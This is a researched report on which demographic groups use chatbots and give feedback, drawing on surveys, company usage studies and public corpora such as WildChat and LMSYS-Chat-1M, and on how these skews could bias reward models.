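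Pew's education figures come from a year earlier and cover only ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 5,123 adults, about half of people with a bachelor's or postgraduate degree had used it, as had 33% of those with some college and 18% of those with a high school education or less. The most educated adults were nearly three times as likely to have used it as the least educated, about the same as the ratio between the youngest and oldest adults in 2026.

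Employed people in OECD countries were only slightly more likely to use generative AI than unemployed people (41.1% compared with 36.7%). Three quarters of students used it, but only 12.5% of retired and other inactive people did. Among workers, graduates use AI more. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reports Pew's finding that 28% of US workers with a bachelor's degree did at least some of their work with AI in September 2025, compared with 16% of workers without one. A year earlier the figures were 20% and 13%.

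Much of that work may never be used to train a reward model, because the main companies exclude employers' accounts from training by default. The education gap in the training data could therefore be smaller than the education gap in use. How much smaller depends on how many people use personal accounts for work, which these surveys don't record.

Differences in AI use between countries are as large as many of the differences between groups. Digital Watch's *AI is changing how Europeans work and learn* puts AI use at 56% in Norway, 48% in Denmark (the highest in the EU) and 17% in Turkey. Among 16–24-year-olds, use ranged from 44.1% in Romania to 83.5% in Greece, according to The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026). Even in Romania, young people were more likely to use AI than Europeans overall, about a third of whom used it. Official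 surveys like these cover mainly richer countries, and company records are a better source for much of the rest of the world.

Young Europeans use AI more than the general population, but the gap depends on the purpose. They were more than four times as likely to use it for formal education (39.3% versus 9.4%), but about equally likely to use it for work (15.8% versus 15.1%). Feedback on homework help will therefore come mostly from young people, while feedback on office tasks may not.

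### How requests differ by social class

Income and education figures show who uses chatbots but not what they type. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) collected both kinds of data from 1,000 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

Participants rated their own standing in society on the MacArthur scale, a ladder with ten rungs. The researchers classed rungs 1–3 as lower, 4–7 as middle and 8–10 as upper. Because most people in the first main round placed themselves in the middle, the researchers recruited 380 people from the two ends in a later round. Participants reported how often and why they used chatbots, then supplied up to ten of their most recent requests, 6,482 in total.

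Participants who identified as upper class used chatbots more often than those who identified as lower class, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Middle- and upper-class participants used them more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants used them more for entertainment, brainstorming, general conversation and general knowledge.

The requests differed modestly by class. They averaged 27.0 words for the lower class, 22.3 for the middle and 18.4 for the upper. Upper-class requests used slightly more abstract words, scoring 2.57 on a five-point concreteness scale compared with 2.66 for the lower class. People from all three classes asked about money, but lower-class requests included how to reduce debt and upper-class requests included how long to invest. On jobs, lower-class users wanted work-from-home positions that required no experience,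 while upper-class users wanted strategies for managing a team.

Bassignana and colleagues offer weak evidence for the claim in their abstract that lower-class users treat chatbots more like people, for example by greeting and thanking them. About 6.3% of lower-class requests contained such expressions, compared with 4.3% of upper-class ones, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test.

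The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a person's class from the words in a request. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three classes equally, while always guessing the most common class scored 25. A reward model could therefore learn something about class from a prompt, but probably not enough to separate the groups' preferences.

Bassignana and colleagues add that the tasks higher-status users favour tend to have answers a developer can check, while the tasks lower-status users favour depend more on human preferences. If so, skewed feedback would do the most damage on the requests that lower-status users make most. This division is rough, because many general-knowledge questions have a correct answer and most summaries have no single correct version.

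People who earn money on a research website are probably more comfortable with technology than the public, and some may have invented requests or had a chatbot generate them. Participants also chose what to share, so embarrassing conversations are likely to be missing. The comparisons of use between classes don't adjust for age or gender, so these could explain some of the apparent class difference. The researchers expect larger differences in the general population, but only a random sample with conversation records could confirm that.

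### Why people stay away

About half of US adults don't use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues asked them why. Each could name several major reasons:

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy of the answers | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
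| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Lack of skill is therefore a much less common obstacle than lack of interest or trust. Training courses might bring in some of the 29%, but would do little for people who understand chatbots and don't want one. Among non-users, 67% think they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and only 5% think it very or extremely likely.

Some of these reasons suggest that non-users would judge answers differently from users. Someone who distrusts chatbots' accuracy might prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty or cites its sources, while an enthusiastic user might prefer a more direct one. If so, leaving out non-users biases the score. This is an inference, because Pew did not ask non-users to compare answers and most pools of raters also exclude them.

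Privacy worries can also reduce feedback from people who already use chatbots, if those worries lead them to stop their chats from being used for training or to avoid the rating buttons.

Six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so at least 11% read them without using a chatbot. These non-users have a stake in how well language models answer, even though they contribute no chatbot feedback.

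### From days of use to feedback

All of these surveys rely on self-reports, which web traffic data can partly check. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an OECD.AI analysis of visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that people under 35 still made up more than half of users in 2026, but that their share had gradually declined since February 2024. Pew's surveys also show older people catching up. In 2024, adults under 30 were 4.6 times as likely as those 65 and over to have used a chatbot. In 2026, they were 2.9 times as likely to use one.

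Frequency is harder to check and less precise. The product formula requires the number of conversations per user, but Pew's daily category includes both people who ask one question a day and the 4% of adults who use chatbots almost constantly. If men are also more common among the most active daily users, the daily ratio of 1.35 understates the gap in conversations.

More use also does not necessarily mean more feedback. If only daily users had conversations, and each had the same number, women would need to rate conversations 1.35 times as often as men to contribute equally, which is a plausible difference. Adults over 65 would need to rate them almost five times as often as people in their thirties and forties.

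## Surveys of which users give feedback

Each group's feedback rate is one of the hardest terms in the product formula to estimate. A few developers have published how often people rate answers, but no chatbot company appears to have published the age, gender or country of its raters. Evidence about raters comes from surveys of volunteers, which mostly ask whether someone has ever given feedback.

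### Published rates of explicit feedback

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an AI coding assistant that Google's programmers use and can rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response. Between 10 March and 11 May 2025, the 372 programmers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated roughly 200 responses (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%).

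Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers, or about a third, pressed either rating button in those nine weeks, even though the researchers had sampled only from people with more than ten requests. Nam and colleagues think programmers have too little reason to interrupt their work to rate responses. Using a language model to judge the tone of follow-up messages, the researchers found praise or complaint in about 8% of turns.

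Scientists seem to give ratings about as rarely. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users left thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a set of AI research tools, and cautions that these ratings come only from self-selecting users. People who clicked links in the reports were more likely to use Asta again than people who gave a thumbs up, which suggests that the raters weren't simply the most committed users.

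Hearts were even rarer in Han and colleagues' count at Meta, at about 0.1% of messages. These percentages have different denominators, and a heart records only approval, so the percentages don't show which product's users are most willing to rate responses. But when rates are this low, a one-percentage-point gap between two groups can considerably change their shares of the feedback.

### The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users

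Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when 14% to 16% of US adults had tried it, according to surveys. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums popular with AI developers, a ChatGPT server on Discord, and Prolific. Of the respondents, 63.1% were men and 77.5% were aged 18–34. Only 4.5% lived in North America and 1.8% in Asia. 41.0% had used AI or data science tools more than casually before ChatGPT, and 21.3% had worked in the field.

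Among these respondents, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons, 62.9% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29.0% had written a comment. These figures don't measure how common rating was among ChatGPT users, because the survey screened people recruited through Prolific by asking whether they had submitted feedback.

Of the respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53.3% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Google's programmers rated something in 2% of their conversations. The products and users differ, but a gap that large suggests that people overstate how often they rate.

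Screening also makes it harder to compare groups. If men had been twice as likely as women to have ever rated an answer, a survey that mainly admitted people who had given feedback would let in more men, but the men and women it admitted would look about equally likely to rate. The 63.1% figure doesn't show that most raters were men either, since the forums, Prolific and ChatGPT itself may all have had more men than women. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that their sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor the users who give feedback.

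### How strong the associations were

The researchers ran 40 chi-square tests. Each test compares the number of people with each combination of two characteristics, such as daily use and having rated an answer, with the number expected if the characteristics were unrelated. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 40 tests would look significant by chance even if nothing were related, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

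They measured the strength of each association with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the observed counts differ from the expected ones, n is the number of people, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. When the outcome is yes or no, k is 2, and V² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the other characteristic accounts for.

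Eight associations survived the correction, and three of them link a kind of user to a kind of feedback:

| Association | V | V² |
|---|---|---|
| How often someone uses ChatGPT, and having used thumbs | 0.166 | 2.8% |
| Earlier use of AI tools, and having written a comment | 0.154 | 2.4% |
| Region, and having written a comment | 0.192 | 3.7% |

Daily users were especially likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. The researchers don't say which regions' users commented more. Both tests on comments cover only 378 people, because ChatGPT showed the comment box only after a user had pressed one of the thumbs buttons.

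All three associations are weak. Cooper and Zafiroglu call the association with region moderate, but they used the cut-off for tables with at least four categories on each side. Whether someone wrote a comment has only two categories, and in that case a Cramér's V below 0.30 is weak by the usual convention.

Otherwise, demographic groups gave each type of feedback at fairly similar rates. For the use of thumbs, V was 0.080 with gender and 0.059 with age, and neither was close to significant. The strongest association in all 40 tests, at 0.319, was between using thumbs and rating regenerated answers. People who gave one kind of feedback tended to give the other, so rating may depend more on personal habit than on age or gender. Habitual raters might still have tastes that other users don't share.

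A weak V can still correspond to a sizeable gap. If 41% of the 378 people had used AI tools before, as in the full sample, a V of 0.154 would mean that about 47% of those users had written a comment, compared with about 32% of the others.

The result for daily users is harder to interpret, because someone who uses ChatGPT more has more chances to rate. If every user has a 2% chance of rating each conversation, someone with ten conversations has an 18% chance of rating at least one, and someone with a hundred has an 87% chance. The survey could therefore have found this association even if frequent users did not rate a larger share of their conversations. The product formula already counts their extra conversations, so treating this result as a higher feedback rate would count them twice.

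### Feedback on other software

*Voice of the Users* (Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe, 2020), an older survey that didn't screen for people who had given feedback, asked 1,040 people whether they had ever written about software in an app store, on a product forum or on social media. About 31% had, and more than three quarters of those people had used only one of these places.

| Group | People | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
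|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 571 | 20.3% | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Women | 454 | 14.5% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Under 18 | 61 | 6.6% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Ages 35–44 | 50 | 34.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Have worked in software | 171 | 27.5% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| Have not | 869 | 16.3% | 12.2% | 6.0% |

Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to have written an app store review and 2.2 times as likely to have posted on a product forum. The difference on social media could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, the gap on forums gives a V of only about 0.14, because V stays low when few people do something, even if one group is twice as likely to do it as another.

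People aged 35–44 wrote the most in all three places, but there were only 50 of them, so the true figures could be well over ten points higher or lower. Of those who used a computer for more than eight hours a day, 23.6% had posted on forums, compared with 9.4% of those who used one for one to four hours.

Tizard and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, public places in Auckland and a pool of volunteers at a German university, and 62% of their respondents were students. They didn't adjust the gender comparison for profession, so some of the gap may arise because more men work in software. The gap may also vary between countries. Tizard and colleagues cite a study by Guzman and colleagues, who guessed the gender of Apple app store reviewers from their usernames and found that men wrote 83% of the reviews in India but women wrote 67% in Australia.

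Product forums are public, and some of their regular users know a lot about the software. A chatbot's thumbs buttons are private and take one click, so whatever discourages women from posting on forums may not discourage them from rating answers. Thumbs ratings are more like star ratings in an app store, which 52% of respondents had given, compared with 18% who had written a review. The survey doesn't break star ratings down by gender or age, so although it gives some reason to expect more written comments from men, it gives little reason to expect more thumbs ratings from them.

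The results for experience generalize better. People who had worked in software wrote more feedback about software, and people who had used AI tools before wrote more comments to ChatGPT. Neither sample was random, but the two surveys recruited different people and asked about different products. If the pattern holds, written comments on chatbots will overrepresent people with technical backgrounds, who may want shorter explanations or more code than other users.

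### Why many users never rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 respondents the main reason they had given ChatGPT no feedback. The most common answer, from 27 people (34.6%), was that they hadn't known they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and saw no need, and seven were unsure how. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't help.

The 17 satisfied users gave no feedback, so a lack of feedback doesn't always mean disapproval. The 27 who didn't know about the buttons came from a sample that knew far more about AI than the public, so lack of awareness could be more common among ordinary users. But more than three years have passed since then, and more people may now know about the buttons.

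For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers, retired people and domestic workers, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. Four of these five said they hadn't known they could give feedback, and all five tended to give up when a conversation went badly.

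Sharma and colleagues count both button presses and corrections made in conversation as feedback. Inexperienced users may therefore be missing from implicit feedback too, if they leave without saying what went wrong. The experienced users often rephrased their requests, which a developer can detect, but they also started new chats, switched to other chatbots or fixed the answer themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest one way experience could affect who gives feedback.

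The design of feedback buttons may add to the problem. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products and features that ask for feedback, and had 24 experts at eBay assess 12 of them. They found that feedback tools were often hard to find, used unclear wording and did little to show users what they would gain. A button that only experienced users find will collect mostly their opinions. Frik and colleagues say that user feedback may be more representative than the judgements of trained annotators, but this is more plausible for a tool that everyone notices.

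More people give feedback when asked directly. In the software survey, about two thirds of those who had given an app a star rating did so only when the app asked, compared with about a third of those who had written a review. Sharma and colleagues also tested a chatbot interface with six added aids for giving feedback, and their 20 participants gave more and better feedback than with ChatGPT's ordinary interface. Neither result shows whether the extra feedback came from groups that rarely give it. A company could find out by asking for ratings in a random sample of conversations and comparing the people who answer with those who rate unprompted.

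## Company records of what people use chatbots for

Chatbot companies can see every request and rating, so they could use their records to answer questions that surveys can't. But they mostly publish the share of requests on each topic, with some estimates of users' gender, age and country. These figures are still useful because people can only give feedback on the kinds of request they make.

### How machines sort private conversations

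Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI counts the topics of ChatGPT messages without anyone reading them. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A program removed identifying details. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

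To check the labels, OpenAI staff labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their answers with the model's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two sets of labels match and p_e is how often they would match by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Between people | Between the model and people's most common answer |
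|---|---|---|
| Is the message related to work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Which broad topic is it about? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Was the user satisfied? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

People often disagreed with each other about a message's topic, so some of the model's apparent mistakes are due to unclear categories. Its errors didn't fully cancel out in the totals, because it chose technical help and self-expression less often than people did, and practical guidance more often. The published shares for coding and companionship are therefore probably a little low, though 149 messages are too few to tell by how much.

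The sampling also affects the totals, because the researchers took one message per conversation. A sixty-message debugging session counts the same as a single question. OpenAI calls the results shares of messages, but they are closer to shares of conversations. Implicit feedback accumulates with every turn, so topics that lead to long conversations could supply more of it than these shares suggest.

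An outside vendor matched about 130,000 users to publicly available data on their jobs and education, and released only results covering at least 100 people. This protects privacy, but it leaves seven occupational groups, including construction, farming and cleaning, out of the breakdown of work-related requests. These groups have the fewest users in the sample, and a reward model is also most likely to miss their preferences.

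Anthropic uses a similar system called Clio, which sorts conversations into thousands of topics.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

In July 2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas tailored to the user, made up about 29% of messages. Writing and information seeking each made up about 24%. In two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text rather than write something new.

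Computer programming averaged 4.2% of messages over the whole sample. The technical help category, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. If programming's share fell at the same rate, it was below 3% by July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to coding tools outside ChatGPT.

Personal ChatGPT accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 3% of them is nearly 80 million a day. If OpenAI has a coverage gap in coding, it is probably not because too few people ask about it.

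Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%, much less than many accounts of chatbot companionship suggest. Zao-Sanders, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but he relied on online articles and posts, and people probably post more about an AI companion than about a reworded email. OpenAI's figures are also limited, because the sample excludes users who give their age as under 18 and the classifier's instructions count a request for tips on reducing stress as health, not personal reflection. The small share of messages is still compatible with Pew's figures for emotional support if people seek it only occasionally.

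Requests vary sharply by occupation. Technical help accounted for 37% of work-related messages from people in computer jobs, 16% of those from engineers and scientists, and about 8% of those from everyone else. Programmers therefore probably supply much of the feedback on code, even on a general-purpose chatbot.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends them to September 2026 but excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, which OpenAI says probably understates technical use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. Multimedia, which covers making and analysing images, grew fastest and reached 7.8% of messages. Its share had already passed 7% a year earlier, so it rose only modestly over the full year.

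### Requests from organisations

Those totals leave out workplace accounts. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers buy and manage for their staff. The study sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, six months after each adopted the product, into 60 categories. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital tasks. Many also asked about legal, financial and tax matters.

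The choice of categories affects such rankings. OpenAI's list has four categories for coding (planning and creating, debugging, modifying, and explaining) but only one for documentation and technical writing, so coding ranks lower than it would as a single category.

Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. The early-career group included entry-level staff, students, trainees and interns. In OpenAI's full set of job titles, 61% of the people in the student, trainee and intern level had the title "student", so some of the heaviest "workplace" use could be coursework. At the average organisation, about 30% of active users had missing or uninformative titles, or were contractors and temporary staff whose titles didn't show their seniority.

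OpenAI doesn't train on these conversations unless the organisation opts in, so little of this use is likely to affect a reward model. Among US public companies, those with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 for the others. If people at smaller firms more often use personal accounts for work, the work requests available for training will over-represent people at those firms. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues couldn't test this, because they had no data on personal accounts and some firms without ChatGPT Enterprise may use a rival's product.

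### How much more coding Claude gets

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues compare programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages with its 33% share of Claude conversations, a figure from an Anthropic study by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025). Claude's share is about eight times as large, but it covers only conversations that might relate to work. Among ChatGPT's work-related messages, the share seeking technical help fell from 18% in July 2024 to just over 10% in July 2025. Claude's programming share was about two to three times those figures. The ratio for programming alone was probably higher, since technical help also includes mathematics and data analysis.

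| Product and what was counted | Period | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT personal accounts, all messages | July 2025 | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24%, multimedia 7%, technical help 5% |
| ChatGPT personal accounts, all messages | May 2024 to June 2025 | Programming 4.2%, relationships and reflection 1.9%, games and role play 0.4% |
| ChatGPT personal accounts, work-related messages | July 2025 | Writing 40%, practical guidance 24%, technical help just over 10% |
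| ChatGPT personal accounts, all messages | April to June 2026 | Multimedia 7.8% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, weekly active users | October 2025 to March 2026 | Documentation and technical writing over 50%, technical digital tasks nearly 50% |
| Claude, work-related conversations | Published 2025 | Programming 33% |

The Enterprise percentages count people who made a given type of request at least once in a week, so they can add up to more than 100% and will usually be larger than shares of messages.

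What people use Claude for has also changed since 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up a smaller share of use in February 2026 than in November 2025, and that the average conversation involved slightly lower-paid work. The June edition separates conversations in the chatbot and Cowork, another Anthropic product, from API traffic, which is useful here because Anthropic's training rules differ for consumers and businesses.

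### Gender, age and country

OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender, so Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues compared the first names of 1.1 million users with public lists of men's and women's names. They left out names that were missing from the lists or that the lists classified differently. In the first months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of the remaining weekly users had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names accounted for more than half of use in early 2026, and their share was still growing.

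This agrees with Pew's finding that equal shares of American men and women use ChatGPT. But the 48% counts each weekly user once, however many messages they sent, so men and women could still differ in how many conversations they have, just as Pew found they differ in daily chatbot use. Guessing gender from names also works only for users whose names are on the lists, and those users may differ from the rest.

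ChatGPT users with feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while users with masculine names sent relatively more about technical help, seeking information and multimedia. A reward model trained on ChatGPT feedback might therefore lean towards women's preferences on cover letters and men's on code, even if equal numbers of men and women use ChatGPT.

Age skews the totals more. Among adults who gave their age, those aged 18–25 sent about 46% of messages. But people over 35 sent a larger share in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier in nearly every country OpenAI tracks, and their share rose by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia.

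Use is also spreading geographically. Between May 2024 and May 2025, ChatGPT use grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP per head of $10,000–40,000. In early 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person. A country can climb several places in this ranking and still send far fewer messages per person than the leaders.

Requests also vary by country. More than one in ten messages from Brazil and Colombia involved multimedia, so Latin American users may influence how ChatGPT makes images more than how it writes.

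### New and long-standing users

Anthropic found that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the analysis used a million conversations from one week in February 2026, and that people who had used Claude for at least six months still succeeded more often after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country.

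Anthropic attributes the difference to better habits that these users have learned. Some of it could instead arise because people who kept getting poor answers left within six months, and adjusting for the task or country wouldn't correct for that. Either way, a company that learns from long-standing users will see fewer of the vague or badly worded requests that beginners make, and will have less evidence about how best to answer them.

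In a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If users rated the same share of answers throughout, each would give one and a half times as many ratings a day as a newcomer. OpenAI also reported that they had tried twice as many kinds of task, but this is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour, because the number of things a person has ever tried can only go up.

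Success could skew implicit feedback the other way, because people who get good answers have fewer reasons to complain or correct the chatbot. Newer users might therefore supply more corrections per conversation, unless they give up.

### From requests to ratings

A product that attracts many programmers should collect more feedback on code, but how much more depends on how often people rate each kind of answer:

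share of feedback on a task ∝ share of conversations × feedback rate for that task

Suppose coding makes up 33% of conversations on one product and 10% on another, and users of both rate coding answers half as often as other answers. Coding would then supply about 20% of the first product's feedback and 5% of the second's, so the first product's share would still be about four times as large. The second product would have the larger share only if the first product's users were much more reluctant to rate code than the second's.

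Programmers who use a chatbot for debugging also ask it for recipes and travel plans, so a coding-heavy product could have aggregation bias in everyday advice as well as a coverage gap in fiction. A product with a broader user base would have different skews. These are inferences from who uses each product, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the ratings needed to test them.

OpenAI has at least some of the data. To test its satisfaction labels, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found roughly 60,000 rated answers that the user had followed with another message. Given how fast traffic grew that year, the sample should contain around 45 million user messages, so the rate of explicit feedback would be a little over 0.1%. This rough estimate leaves out anyone who rated an answer and then left. Thumbs up made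 up 86% of the ratings. The researchers don't say how often people rated code compared with essays, or who did the rating.

They do break down implicit feedback by topic, using a model to label the user's next message as satisfied or dissatisfied. Satisfied messages outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia. If a company trained on labels like these, complaints would come disproportionately from people making images or solving technical problems. But the labels are poor evidence about any single answer, because after a user gave a thumbs down, the model was about as likely to label the next message satisfied as dissatisfied.

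Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI employees or paid contractors wrote *How Organizations Use AI*, and OpenAI staff worked with academics on *How People Use ChatGPT*. The company released 100,000 machine-labelled WildChat messages so that others could examine its topic labels, but it withheld the instructions for the satisfaction labels. It also has commercial reasons to limit what it reveals, which it says is partly why it studied only a random sample of its public-company customers. OpenAI could publish ratings by topic without collecting new data, because it already has the ratings and a system for labelling topics. Doing so would reveal little about any individual.

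## Public collections of chatbot conversations

Outsiders can't read the conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic store, but they can download millions of users' conversations with chatbots that researchers have published. The best-known collections are LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Both came from free websites that attracted unusual visitors, so neither is a representative sample of chatbot users. Researchers have still used both to study how often people praise or correct a chatbot, and whether training on those reactions improves the chatbot.

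### How researchers gathered the conversations

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a website where people could test 25 language models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two unnamed models, or compare two they picked. The researchers published rankings of the models to keep people interested, so some visitors probably came to test a model rather than to get something done. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4. Most complaints in this corpus are therefore about answers from models that were weak even in 2023.

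To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning models and data. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. The first full release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Zhao and colleagues report 1,009,245 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), although they also give a total of 1,039,785. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025.

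People unwilling to have their chats published presumably avoided WildChat, which matters because privacy is one of the main reasons people give for avoiding chatbots altogether. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) suggests that WildChat may instead have attracted people comfortable with technology, people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. These are guesses, since WildChat's users are anonymous.

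User messages average 296 tokens (words or parts of words) in WildChat, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This fits the idea that WildChat's visitors more often had a real task to finish.

### Languages and countries

Zhao and colleagues used software to identify the language of each turn in several corpora, including ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share.

| Language | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | ShareGPT |
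|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0% | 52.9% | 92.4% |
| Chinese | 2.5% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Russian | 2.8% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| French | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| German | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Other | 11.3% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

Languages other than English make up 7.65% of ShareGPT, 22% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 47% of WildChat. This table includes Portuguese under "other", but in Zheng and colleagues' own count it is the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M, after English.

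WildChat has about four times as much Russian as Spanish, although Spanish has far more speakers worldwide. Training a reward model on it would therefore provide much more evidence about good answers in Russian than in Spanish, and would probably leave a gap in the model's coverage of Spanish.

By IP address, 21.6% of WildChat's users were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong, followed by the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and Canada. None of the nine places that Zhao and colleagues list is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The large shares from Russia and China support the suggestion that some people used WildChat because they couldn't easily access ChatGPT.

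### Coding and fiction

Coding is the largest subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning and asked GPT-4 to summarise each cluster. Five clusters concerned coding and software. The researchers say most questions were about these subjects, but that would require the five clusters to be much larger, on average, than the other 15. The researchers also left out prompts longer than 1,536 characters, which would exclude many requests to edit a long document.

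In WildChat, coding made up 6.7% of a sample of English conversations, close to the 4.2% that OpenAI found for programming in personal ChatGPT accounts. Help with writing, including creative writing, made up 61.9%. Zhao and colleagues used a program to classify the first message of each conversation, so the WildChat figures don't cover later requests.

Gupta and colleagues measured fiction more carefully. They removed English WildChat conversations whose wording made fiction unlikely, then used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify the rest from their first three exchanges. To check the model, all three researchers labelled the same 300 conversations by hand. It identified 94% of the requests for fiction, and 97% of its flags were correct. Their broad definition of fiction includes role play, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters.

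Of 573,453 English conversations, 34% involved fiction. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell almost fivefold, to 7.1%.

The difference comes from a small number of very prolific users. About 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction, so this group is about 200 people. Their fiction conversations make up more than a quarter of all English conversations in WildChat. If a developer trained a reward model on WildChat without limiting each person's contribution, those 200 people could largely determine which stories it learned to score highly.

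These users' tastes may well differ from other readers'. About half of the fiction conversations were fan fiction, which uses characters from existing books, games or shows, and 27% were sexually explicit. Gupta and colleagues found that users often wanted familiar plots and happy endings, and they note that other researchers usually rate AI-written stories lower for being predictable. A reward model trained on these users' reactions might favour clichés even for someone who wanted an original story.

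### Sexual content and attempts to get round safety rules

OpenAI's moderation tool flags sexual, violent or hateful text. Zhao and colleagues used it and found toxic content in 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual. Zheng and colleagues found at least one flagged message in about 5% of conversations in the full LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 62% of those conversations had sexual content.

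These rates depend heavily on the tool. A second program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%. When Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of them to be toxic, so each tool on its own probably misses many toxic messages.

Many developers would remove toxic conversations before training. By Gupta and colleagues' counts, this would remove 35% of the English fiction conversations but only about 7% of the rest. Safety is a good reason to filter, but filtering would affect some users much more than others and so change whose feedback remains.

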